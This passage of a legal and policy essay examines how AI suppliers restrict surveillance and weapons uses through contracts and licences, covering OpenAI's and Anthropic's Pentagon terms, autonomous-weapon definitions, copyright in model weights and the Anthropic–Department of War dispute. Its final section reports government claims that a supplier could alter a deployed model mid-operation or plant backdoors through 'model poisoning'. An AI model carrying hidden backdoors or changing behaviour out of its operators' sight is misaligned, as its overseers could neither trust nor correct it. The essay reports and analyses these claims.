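The word "intentionally" makes a breach depend on someone's state of mind. An auditor can learn from a log that the system processed 40,000 Americans' messages, but not whether anybody meant it to. Allison-Hope and Levine point to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government targets foreigners abroad without a warrant and collects large volumes of Americans' data in the process. If an analyst ran that data through the model, the Department could say that the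 foreigners were the target and that the Americans' data was collected along with theirs.

The March sentence also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so it may ban domestic surveillance whether or not those laws forbid it, or ban only the surveillance they forbid. On the narrower reading, the Army unit may follow the protester whenever it has lawful authority. The February text similarly bars domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act (an 1878 law that limits the use of soldiers as police) and other laws permit it. In both cases the outsider has to answer a question of public law before applying the contract.

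Read broadly, though, the March addition is stricter than Anthropic's exclusion because it omits the word "mass", so deliberately following even one citizen is a breach. Taken literally, it also forbids the search for the hiker, if the hiker is American. Nobody would complain about that search, but a supplier that has to overlook some breaches will find it harder to insist on others. The clause also protects only "U.S. persons and nationals", roughly citizens and permanent residents. It would not have protected the undocumented migrants whom federal agents tracked in Minnesota, even if the Department had done the tracking.

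According to OpenAI, the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The quoted clauses omit this promise, although it is the easiest to check. OpenAI hosts the service, so it should be able to tell whether the NSA has an account.

#### Fixing today's law as the standard

A contract that relies on Department policy is weak because the Department can rewrite that policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so its systems must stay within those rules even if they later change. This is a good answer if the contract works that way, but in the published clauses only Directive 3000.09 has a full date, 25 January 2023, and that date appears in the sentence about testing. The phrase about human control has no date, and "applicable law"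 ordinarily means the law in force when somebody acts. Unless an unpublished part of the contract fixes the date for everything else, the Department's lawyers could argue that later versions of the rules apply.

Allison-Hope and Levine criticise "all lawful use" as a general standard. They don't address OpenAI's reply, but most of their argument holds despite it. The US has no federal privacy law, so a contract that holds the parties to the law as it stands today has the same gap. Governments also sometimes signal that they don't intend to follow their own laws. And a company that accepts national law as its limit in the US will find it harder to refuse a government whose laws are worse.

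They would use international human rights law as the standard instead. That would help a supplier decide what to forbid more than it would help anyone tell whether a customer had broken the rule. Human rights lawyers ask whether surveillance was necessary and proportionate, and honest outsiders can easily disagree about that. A supplier could use human rights law to choose its restrictions and then write them in plainer terms.

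### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A supplier could also borrow an official definition, such as the one in Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator can override but that can fire without the operator doing anything. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed. The change makes little difference because the Directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) also points out, so a second program cannot fill the role.

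The Directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover an unarmed drone that finds people, at least until someone connects the drone to a weapon. The Directive also does not ban autonomous weapons, but requires three senior officials to approve them before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. Weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous are also exempt, which makes the exemption depend on intention again. A supplier that copied the definition into a contract would have to add a prohibition and leave out the exemptions.

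Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. States came closer to agreement a few weeks later. On 4 September 2026, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, adopted a working description by consensus. The description, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target, and so cause death, without its human operator stepping in.

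According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair said this should be read in terms of what a system can do, and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function. This helps outsiders a great deal, because an inspector can test what a drone does but not what its maker wanted. The chair also said that soldiers choose the target when they pick out a particular formation themselves, but that a system is an autonomous weapon if they give it a category and it decides which members to attack. In the drone's case, soldiers who specify "those three men beside the truck" have chosen the target, while soldiers who specify only "people" have left the choice to the drone.

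A test of capability can also cover too much. The expert group's earlier drafts, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the weapon and the other components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without that data, so the station was not functionally integrated and was not part of the weapon. The newer wording, "operating together", is looser. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed, but on a literal reading any sensor that can feed a targeting network might count as a component. The Army's hiker-search drone would then be part of an autonomous weapon if it shared a network with one.

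The UN description leaves out weapons that only injure or disable, which the Pentagon's definition covers. Like the ICRC's definition, it also leaves out software that ranks targets for an officer to approve. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted the second omission in an earlier draft, citing Israel's reported use of such systems in Gaza. The adopted wording still depends on the absence of human intervention.

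The rest of the UN text has gaps too. In August 2026, the ICRC objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the July draft had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The draft had also dropped an earlier rule limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Without that rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a civilian bus because soldiers had used it, even though it might be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. The text then got weaker, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down". In the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by a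 few delegations.

The ICRC's proposed ban is a good model for a supplier wording a restriction. It would prohibit weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. An inspector could apply it to the drone detector just by reading the detector's list of categories, which has one entry.

The review conference in November did not turn any of this into law. The convention works by consensus, and the US, Russia and other major military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. A supplier can still bind a customer to the September description by putting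 it in their contract. The contract should quote the description in full, because "the UN definition" may mean something else by 2028.

The UN text does little to strengthen a clause like OpenAI's, which applies only where law or policy requires human control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards.

### Where the wordings disagree

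The table shows how each wording applies to the Army unit's four uses. For the two official definitions, it assumes a supplier has banned whatever they cover. "Unclear" means a competent lawyer could argue either side.

| Wording | Lost hiker | Protest count | One named person | Ranked targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence: active deployment of weaponry | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear: is choosing the target part of deploying the weapon? |
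| Licence: building or optimising weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless the unit retrains the detector on its strikes |
| Licence: military surveillance | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Licence: real-time biometric identification for law enforcement | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden only if software recognises the person live | Allowed |
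| Anthropic's two exclusions | Allowed | Unclear: many people, no identities | Allowed: one person is not "mass" | Allowed: an officer approves |
| OpenAI, February | Allowed | Depends on the law on soldiers as police | Depends on the same law | Allowed, unless law or policy requires more than the officer's approval |
| OpenAI, March addition | Forbidden if taken literally | Unclear: is counting "monitoring"? | Forbidden, or allowed when lawful, depending on the reading | Not covered |
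| Ban based on Directive 3000.09 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the weapon cannot attack without the officer |
| Ban based on the UN description | Allowed, unless the drone can feed an autonomous weapon | As for the hiker | As for the hiker | Allowed if the weapon cannot attack without the officer |

The wordings written for autonomous weapons all allow an AI system to rank targets. Only the ban on military surveillance probably prohibits this, and it does so more or less by accident. A supplier that objects to machine-made target lists therefore has to prohibit them explicitly, for instance by forbidding customers to use the output "to choose, rank or filter people or objects for attack".

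If the supplier objects only to careless approval, it needs a measurable sign of carelessness. Suppose the officer approves all 200 targets presented in an hour. A log of approvals would show that the officer spent an average of 18 seconds on each target and refused none. People will disagree about whether 18 seconds is enough, but they can agree on the figure. A clause could set a minimum time, or require the officer to open the footage before approving.

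### A test for a usable clause

A clause is ready to use if someone who didn't draft it can tell from it who acts, on whom, with what output, and which record would show a breach. OpenAI's ban on "unconstrained monitoring" names the Department as the actor and US persons as the protected group, but it doesn't specify an output or a record, so an auditor would not know what to ask for.

For the drone service, a clause on surveillance could run like this:

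> Neither the customer nor anyone who receives its results may link detections of the same person across more than ten minutes of footage, unless that person is the subject of an open missing-person case. The customer must record a case number for each search flight and keep every linked path for one year.

And one on weapons:

> Neither the customer nor anyone who receives its detections may send them, directly or through other software, to a system that aims or fires a weapon, or use them to choose, rank or filter people or objects for attack. The customer keeps a list of every program and organisation that receives detections.

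The hiker search is allowed because it has a case number. The protest count is also allowed, because producing a total involves no linking. A supplier that objects to this would have to forbid counting as well. Following the named person is a breach once the path is longer than ten minutes, and the evidence is a stored path with no case number. Ranking targets is a breach, and the targeting program should appear on the list of recipients.

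Precise clauses have their own weaknesses. A police unit could stop tracking after nine minutes and start again to get around a time limit, so the supplier should add a general sentence against splitting up a forbidden use. Applying that sentence takes judgement, but it would be needed only in unusual cases. A unit could also open a false missing-person case, though an auditor could ask who had reported the person missing. The most serious weakness is that the customer writes the records and may leave the targeting program off the list. The clause should therefore specify who may inspect the records and make a missing or false record a breach in itself.

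## Putting the restriction in a licence: what the law will enforce

A clause binds only those who have accepted it. Suppliers usually get that acceptance through a licence, in which the owner of something permits others to use it on stated terms. The licence matters most for open-weight models, because the supplier cannot cut off a user by closing an account, and the model may pass through several firms before it reaches someone who wants to use it for surveillance.

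### How a ban travels with the model

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) made the main case for licences with behavioural-use clauses. A developer worried about misuse could withhold its model, as OpenAI at first did with most of GPT-2, an early language model, or publish it with ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce. Legislation was slow, but a licence would let the developer publish the model and still have grounds to sue anyone who broke the terms.

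One of their examples is close to the drone detector. IBM had published a program that recognises objects in pictures, with a factsheet listing its poor performance in dim light and at low resolution. Contractor and colleagues use these weaknesses to justify a ban on using it "in the context of law enforcement, security, or surveillance". That justification would no longer hold once the program improved. A supplier that objects to surveillance itself needs a clause that doesn't depend on the software performing badly.

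Their sample licence is meant to bind everyone who receives the software. Anyone who uses the software accepts the licence, and anyone who distributes it, changed or unchanged, must include a complete copy of the licence. After a breach, the developer may end the licence, demand that the user return or destroy all copies, and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year. The seven licences that McDuff and colleagues studied in 2024 all require the original restrictions to stay with the model. The idea of passing on licence terms comes from "copyleft" software licences, which oblige people who build on free code to release their own work on the same terms.

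These licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found that, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the licences' share of licensed repositories rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% a year later, when 41,700 repositories used them. Much of that growth came from the image generator Stable Diffusion and its offshoots. The licences ranked only fourth by downloads.

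*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger count. Of 1.7 million models on the site, almost 650,000 had a licence and more than a million had none. Behavioural-use licences covered 12.1% of the licensed models, and conventional open-source licences covered 61.5%. The paper presents this as continued growth. The number of models with behavioural-use licences had grown (12.1% of 650,000 is about 79,000), but their share had halved in little more than a year. The two counts may group licences differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

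Few of these licences seem to be aimed at armies. McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could assemble a licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Users created 308 licences in 14 months and rarely chose the clauses on warfare or on injury and death. The researchers suppose that people who publish text generators don't expect them to hurt anyone, and that robotics may change this.

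They complain mainly that tools for tracking whether users obey a licence are "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find licensed code inside a product, but they can't detect how the customer uses it. McDuff and colleagues suggest public complaint forums, hidden fingerprints in models and watermarks in outputs. None of these would help much with the drone detector. Its output is a list of coordinates, which leaves little room for a watermark, and a fingerprint helps only after somebody obtains the police unit's copy.

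### A condition or a promise

If the supplier finds a breach, the remedies it can seek in a US court depend on a legal distinction that most developers don't know.

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to copy, modify and distribute a work, and a licence is permission to do those things. If the permission depends on a condition that the user doesn't meet, the user had no permission and has infringed the copyright. The owner can then seek an injunction, a court order to stop. If the licence term is only a promise (a covenant), a user who breaks it still has permission. The owner can sue for breach of contract, which normally brings money for whatever the owner lost.

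The leading case on conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source project for controlling model trains. A company run by Matthew Katzer copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the credits and notices of changes that the licence required. The trial court treated these requirements only as promises. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that they were conditions, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them. It also accepted that an author who gives software away can still have an economic interest to protect. Even so, the trial court again refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not proved irreparable harm, and the parties settled in 2010.

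*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is less encouraging for a supplier that wants to forbid surveillance. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, forbade players to use bots. MDY sold a bot called Glider that played the game for its owner. Blizzard argued that a player using Glider had broken the licence, and so infringed copyright each time the computer copied the game into its memory. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, disagreed. A broken term amounts to infringement only if it is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, and a ban on bots is about how people play. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement. (MDY still lost in part, under a separate law against breaking technical locks.)

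A ban on surveillance looks a lot like the ban on bots in *MDY*. A police unit that flies a properly downloaded detector over a demonstration makes no unauthorised copy. The duty to pass the licence on, by contrast, governs distribution, so it resembles the duty to give credit in *Jacobsen*. Copyright therefore seems to protect that duty better than it protects the ban. A drafter should still write "on condition that" in front of the ban, but under *MDY* those words won't settle whether breaking it infringes copyright.

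### Whether there is any copyright to license

All of this assumes that the supplier owns a copyright in the model. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that it probably doesn't.

Henderson and Lemley begin with authorship. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office applies this rule strictly to AI. It treats a prompt as something like instructions to a commissioned artist. The person says what the picture should show, but the machine determines how to carry that out, so the person is not the author. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because developers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets billions of numbers that no human picked.

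They also argue that weights are functional. Copyright doesn't cover a procedure or method of operation, however it is written down, and weights (a model's parameters) are a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who contrasts source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which serve only as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein was writing about free speech, but the contrast also applies to copyright.

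The best argument that copyright covers model weights is that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights. That seems right for a large language model. It seems slightly weaker for a small detector whose maker chose and labelled every training picture by hand, but the creative work there went into the picture collection, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model counts as an adaptation of that collection.

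A supplier has a few other things it might claim to own:

- The training data. US law has no separate right in databases, and a selection earns copyright only if it shows some creativity. Taking everything available on the internet doesn't.
- The program that runs the weights. This may well be protected, but users can swap it for another.
- Memorised text. A supplier could train its model to memorise something the supplier wrote, then claim that every copy of the model contains it. Henderson and Lemley think this unlikely, partly because AI companies are busy telling judges that their models do not contain copies of other people's books.

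Suppliers have an even weaker copyright claim to a model's output, because it usually has no human author. Most disclaim ownership of the output or assign it to the user anyway.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a supplier owns its weights. European courts have disagreed on a related question, whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026), a Munich court found that song lyrics were "reproducibly included" in OpenAI's models. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" without proof that it had stored the works, and that case was on appeal in February 2026. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls the two rulings directly contradictory. Neither ruling gives a supplier rights in its weights. If the Munich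 court is right, songwriters may hold some of the rights in a file that a supplier of open weights is licensing.

Meta has come closest to testing the point. After its first Llama language model leaked in 2023, it sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices.

### What is left for contract law

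Without a copyright, the supplier can still sue the people who agreed to its terms. Agreement is easy to show. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, note that very few users read such terms, but most US courts require only that the user had reasonable notice of them. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's page has to click to accept the terms, but someone who finds a copy elsewhere may never see them.

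Preemption is a further obstacle. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contract law is state law. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that courts can generally enforce a contract because it binds only its parties, while copyright applies against everyone. In 2022 the Second Circuit took the opposite view and rejected an attempt by the lyrics site Genius to use its terms of service to stop Google copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that X, formerly Twitter, could not use its terms to run a "private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users.

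Bans on surveillance and weapons have better prospects here than most AI terms. The terms most at risk are those that stop customers from training a competing model, because they concern copying and protect only the supplier's business. A ban on tracking people concerns what happens to those people. The judge in the X case said that state privacy laws fall outside the reach of copyright, and Henderson and Lemley think that very specific clauses, far removed from copying, may survive. So the clause on linking detections for more than ten minutes has a fair chance of being enforced against a customer who signed it.

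A supplier that gave its detector away would win very little in damages if the police used it to follow a demonstrator, because contract damages compensate for the supplier's own loss. The demonstrator has lost a great deal but isn't a party to the contract. A court can order a party to keep its promise, but US courts treat that as the exception. The contract could also fix a sum in advance, though judges tend to strike out such sums if they look like a punishment rather than an estimate of loss.

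These reasons may explain why, as of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no supplier that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, "even in the face of clear evidence of downstream misuse". They also suspect that suppliers don't want to win, because a company that trains its models on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, has little interest in a precedent that strengthens such terms.

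Defenders of the licences reply that most of their effect comes before any lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues point out that large organisations have lawyers who review the licence of every tool, so a ban can lead the customer itself to stop a project. Henderson and Lemley accept some of this, and cite research suggesting that people feel bound by contracts that no court would enforce. But the same effect deters honest researchers. The terms of Llama 3.2, for example, forbid users to get round its safety measures, with no exemption for good-faith testing. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should forbid the bad uses.

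That would be better where the legislature is willing, but it doesn't help much if the government is the user being restrained. For a commercial customer, the licence is still cheap and probably does some good.

### From the developer to the interior ministry

The weak points are easiest to see in an example with four parties. A developer publishes the drone detector as open weights, under a licence that bans surveillance and requires everyone to pass the ban on. A small firm, the fine-tuner, clicks to accept the licence, retrains the detector on footage of crowds, and posts the result under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that forbids no uses. A contractor, the integrator, downloads that version, adds programs that join up people's paths and attach names to them, and sells the package to an interior ministry, which uses it to follow demonstrators.

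| Who | Contract with | Developer's claim if the weights have copyright | Developer's claim if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | The developer | Infringement, for distributing without the licence; possibly an injunction | Breach of contract; probably small damages |
| Integrator | The fine-tuner (MIT terms) and the ministry | Infringement, even if it knew nothing of the ban | Very likely none |
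| Interior ministry | The integrator | Infringement in principle, if a court will hear the case | None |

The right-hand column shows why the dispute over weights matters. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If a fine-tuner releases the model on MIT terms, a developer with a copyright can say that the fine-tuner had no power to grant that permission, so everyone further down is using an unlicensed copy. Without a copyright, one careless upload is enough to free all later users from the restriction.

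The other parties have little to claim from each other. The integrator can't recover its losses from the fine-tuner, because the MIT licence excludes all warranties. If an injunction stopped the integrator from delivering updates, the ministry could sue the integrator for failing to deliver them. The integrator could object to the surveillance only if its own sales contract forbade it, which would be an unusual term in a contract for a surveillance system.

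If the fine-tuner had kept the licence attached, the developer would have a contract with the integrator as well, because under the sample licence of Contractor and colleagues each contributor grants permission directly to each user. But the integrator promises only that neither it nor "any third party subject to Your control" will misuse the software, and it doesn't control an interior ministry. It could give the ministry the software with a copy of the licence, watch the ministry use it to follow demonstrators, and still not be in breach. The ministry would then hold a licensed copy. Following *MDY*, its surveillance would breach the contract but not infringe copyright, so the developer's copyright claim against the ministry is weaker when everyone passes the licence on properly.

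The developer would now find it harder to hold the integrator responsible for copies the ministry makes. In *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court narrowed liability for other people's infringement, and Copyhype (2026) reports a growing view among lawyers that claimants will have to rely more on direct liability.

A better fix is to change what the integrator promises. The licence can require every distributor to write the ban into its contract with the next customer, accept liability for that customer's breaches, and give the developer the right to enforce the ban as a third-party beneficiary. The integrator is also the most useful party to have a claim against, because it has money, other customers and a reputation, and is subject to ordinary courts. A foreign ministry may plead state immunity, since courts tend to regard policing as a sovereign activity, and a supplier's own government may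 have powers to override the licence.

### The objection from free software

The free and open-source software movements reject these licences on principle. Free software advocates define it by four freedoms, the first of which is to run the program for any purpose. The Open Source Definition, the open-source movement's standard for licences, forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor". Military work is such a field, so a licence that excludes it is not open source, even if there are good reasons for the exclusion.

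Some of the objection is practical. Programs are built from hundreds of parts, and if each part came with its author's list of forbidden uses, nobody could be sure what the whole program was allowed to do. Vague bans also make it easy for users to deceive themselves. The licence for JSON, a common data format, says that people shall use the software "for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues observe that most users can persuade themselves they aren't doing evil. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued in *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them* (2012) that a licence against torture would fail because the state enforces licences, and a state that wants to torture will ignore this one.

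The practical clash reaches the drone service itself. Contractor and colleagues note that version 3 of the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, does not let anyone who passes the code on add restrictions. The AGPL-3.0, under which Ultralytics releases YOLO11n, has the same rule. A rescue company that builds its detector on YOLO11n therefore can't simply attach a ban on surveillance when it distributes the result. It would have to negotiate other terms with Ultralytics or start from something else. (If weights have no copyright, the AGPL has no hold on them either, and the company could add whatever terms its customers will sign. It would be a brave company that relied on this.)

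Those who write the licences answer that the alternative to restricted release is often no release at all. OpenAI's early handling of GPT-2 supports this, as do McDuff and colleagues' interviews with developers, who described being torn between sharing their work and worrying about its uses. McDuff and colleagues also stress that they want the clauses to be optional for developers. The licence writers and their critics are unlikely to agree on principle, because the critics are defending the user's freedom, while the licence writers want to protect the people affected by what the user does.

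Stallman's practical point is harder to answer. It is mostly right about ministries and armies acting in their own country, but much less convincing about the firms that supply them, because an integrator that sells to twenty governments can't ignore its home courts the way one of those governments can ignore its own.

### Llama and the Chinese army

In November 2024 Reuters reported a good test case for licence restrictions in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They had trained it further on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and the report gave no evidence that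 a unit had used it in the field.

Meta's terms explicitly banned military use. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also played down the matter, calling a single outdated model irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI, and it does not appear to have sued anyone.

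A lawsuit would probably have achieved little. Meta had a contract with the researchers if they had clicked through its terms, but it may not have had one if they had used a leaked or mirrored copy. It had no lost sales to claim as damages. It might have claimed copyright in the weights, but no company had yet tested in court whether copyright covers them. Even if Meta had won outright in California, it would have had to enforce the judgment against a military academy in Beijing.

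The breach was also unusually easy to find because the researchers had described it in a published paper. Meta would have had no evidence against an army that said nothing, which is the gap McDuff and colleagues complain about.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. A licensor may exempt anyone it likes, so this did not change the legal position. But the clause now barred military use only by other countries, which gave developers elsewhere who had respected the original ban on moral grounds less reason to keep doing so.

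### DeepSeek drops its ban

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further and removed the restriction. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later it released R1, a model trained to reason through problems, under the MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues count this among several cases in which suppliers have switched between behavioural-use and open-source licences. Stable Diffusion moved from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back. The researchers attribute the switching to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

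Reports of military use followed. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records of the army and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify that count, and the US government had an interest in the story. In October 2025 Reuters published its own review of Chinese tenders, patents and research papers, which found about a dozen army tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on DeepSeek's models. Neither the tenders nor the vehicle, which was shown at a trade fair, proves much about use in operations, because they show only what the army wants to buy and what a manufacturer wants to sell.

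The change of licence probably did not cause any of this, because a Chinese company was never likely to sue the Chinese army under the old clause. But the change does affect others, such as an arms maker in a country with working courts. Its lawyers would have rejected R1 when the licence barred "military use", but it can now download the model and build on it without breaking any term. DeepSeek can't withdraw that permission, because a new licence would apply only to later releases, and copies already downloaded would stay under the current one.

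## Restricting a military customer: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A supplier that sells to its own country's armed forces has a known customer, a signed contract and access to the courts, which is more than Meta had against the Chinese army. Anthropic had all of this when it tried to hold the US Department of War to two restrictions, and the Department still shut the company out of its systems. Anthropic's lawsuits made emails, memos and sworn statements public, so outsiders can follow the dispute in unusual detail.

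### The contracts of 2025

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI got a prototype deal of the same size and length that summer. Google and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed in 2025 to build military versions of their models, for uses ranging from logistics to general "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

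Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but they never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Both exclusions were in force when the Department granted the clearance and awarded the $200 million agreement, and it recorded no security concern about them at the time.

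The firms whose platforms gave the Department access to Claude had agreed to these terms. Part of the restriction therefore applied to the military through a contractor, much as a developer's ban applies to an interior ministry through an integrator.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform for AI tools. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Department contract for AI services, which extended the demand to the whole industry.

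If the contract bans mass surveillance, the supplier can object to a programme by showing that it is mass surveillance. Under an "any lawful use" term, the supplier has to show that the programme is illegal, and the Department's lawyers will usually have approved it already. The supplier also has no grounds to object to anything the legislature has not yet forbidden.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, traded emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei based most of his argument on what Claude could do reliably. He wrote that Claude was not yet dependable enough for use in weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance in ways that existing law did not address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its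 user intended. He offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Besides citing reliability, Anthropic maintained that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A better model would resolve the reliability concern but not the conflict with those values, so the Department had some grounds to doubt that the restrictions were temporary.

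Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. He had earlier described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, if Michael's account is accurate, offering exceptions by phone was a mistake. Commanders can plan around a fixed rule, but if an exception requires a phone call, their plan depends on the decision of whoever answers. A supplier that is willing to allow exceptions should write them into the contract beforehand.

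In the other episode, an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it. Michael still listed the question among the reasons to distrust Anthropic. This is awkward for any supplier to an air-gapped network, because it can't see how its model is used and has few ways other than asking to check whether a restriction is being followed.

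### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

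Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks the same day.

The talks continued even then. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal designation letter that day.

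Anthropic began losing business before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

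### What Anthropic could see or switch off

The government's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it thought the Department had crossed a red line. He called Claude a black box, controlled by "a hostile party", that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

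Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They swore that Anthropic only delivers the model and cannot watch or control it afterward. They also said that the Department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate its intended uses, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic, they said, neither runs nor supervises these tests.

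The government offered no evidence against any of this and changed its argument instead. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now described the threat as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a new model before handing it over.

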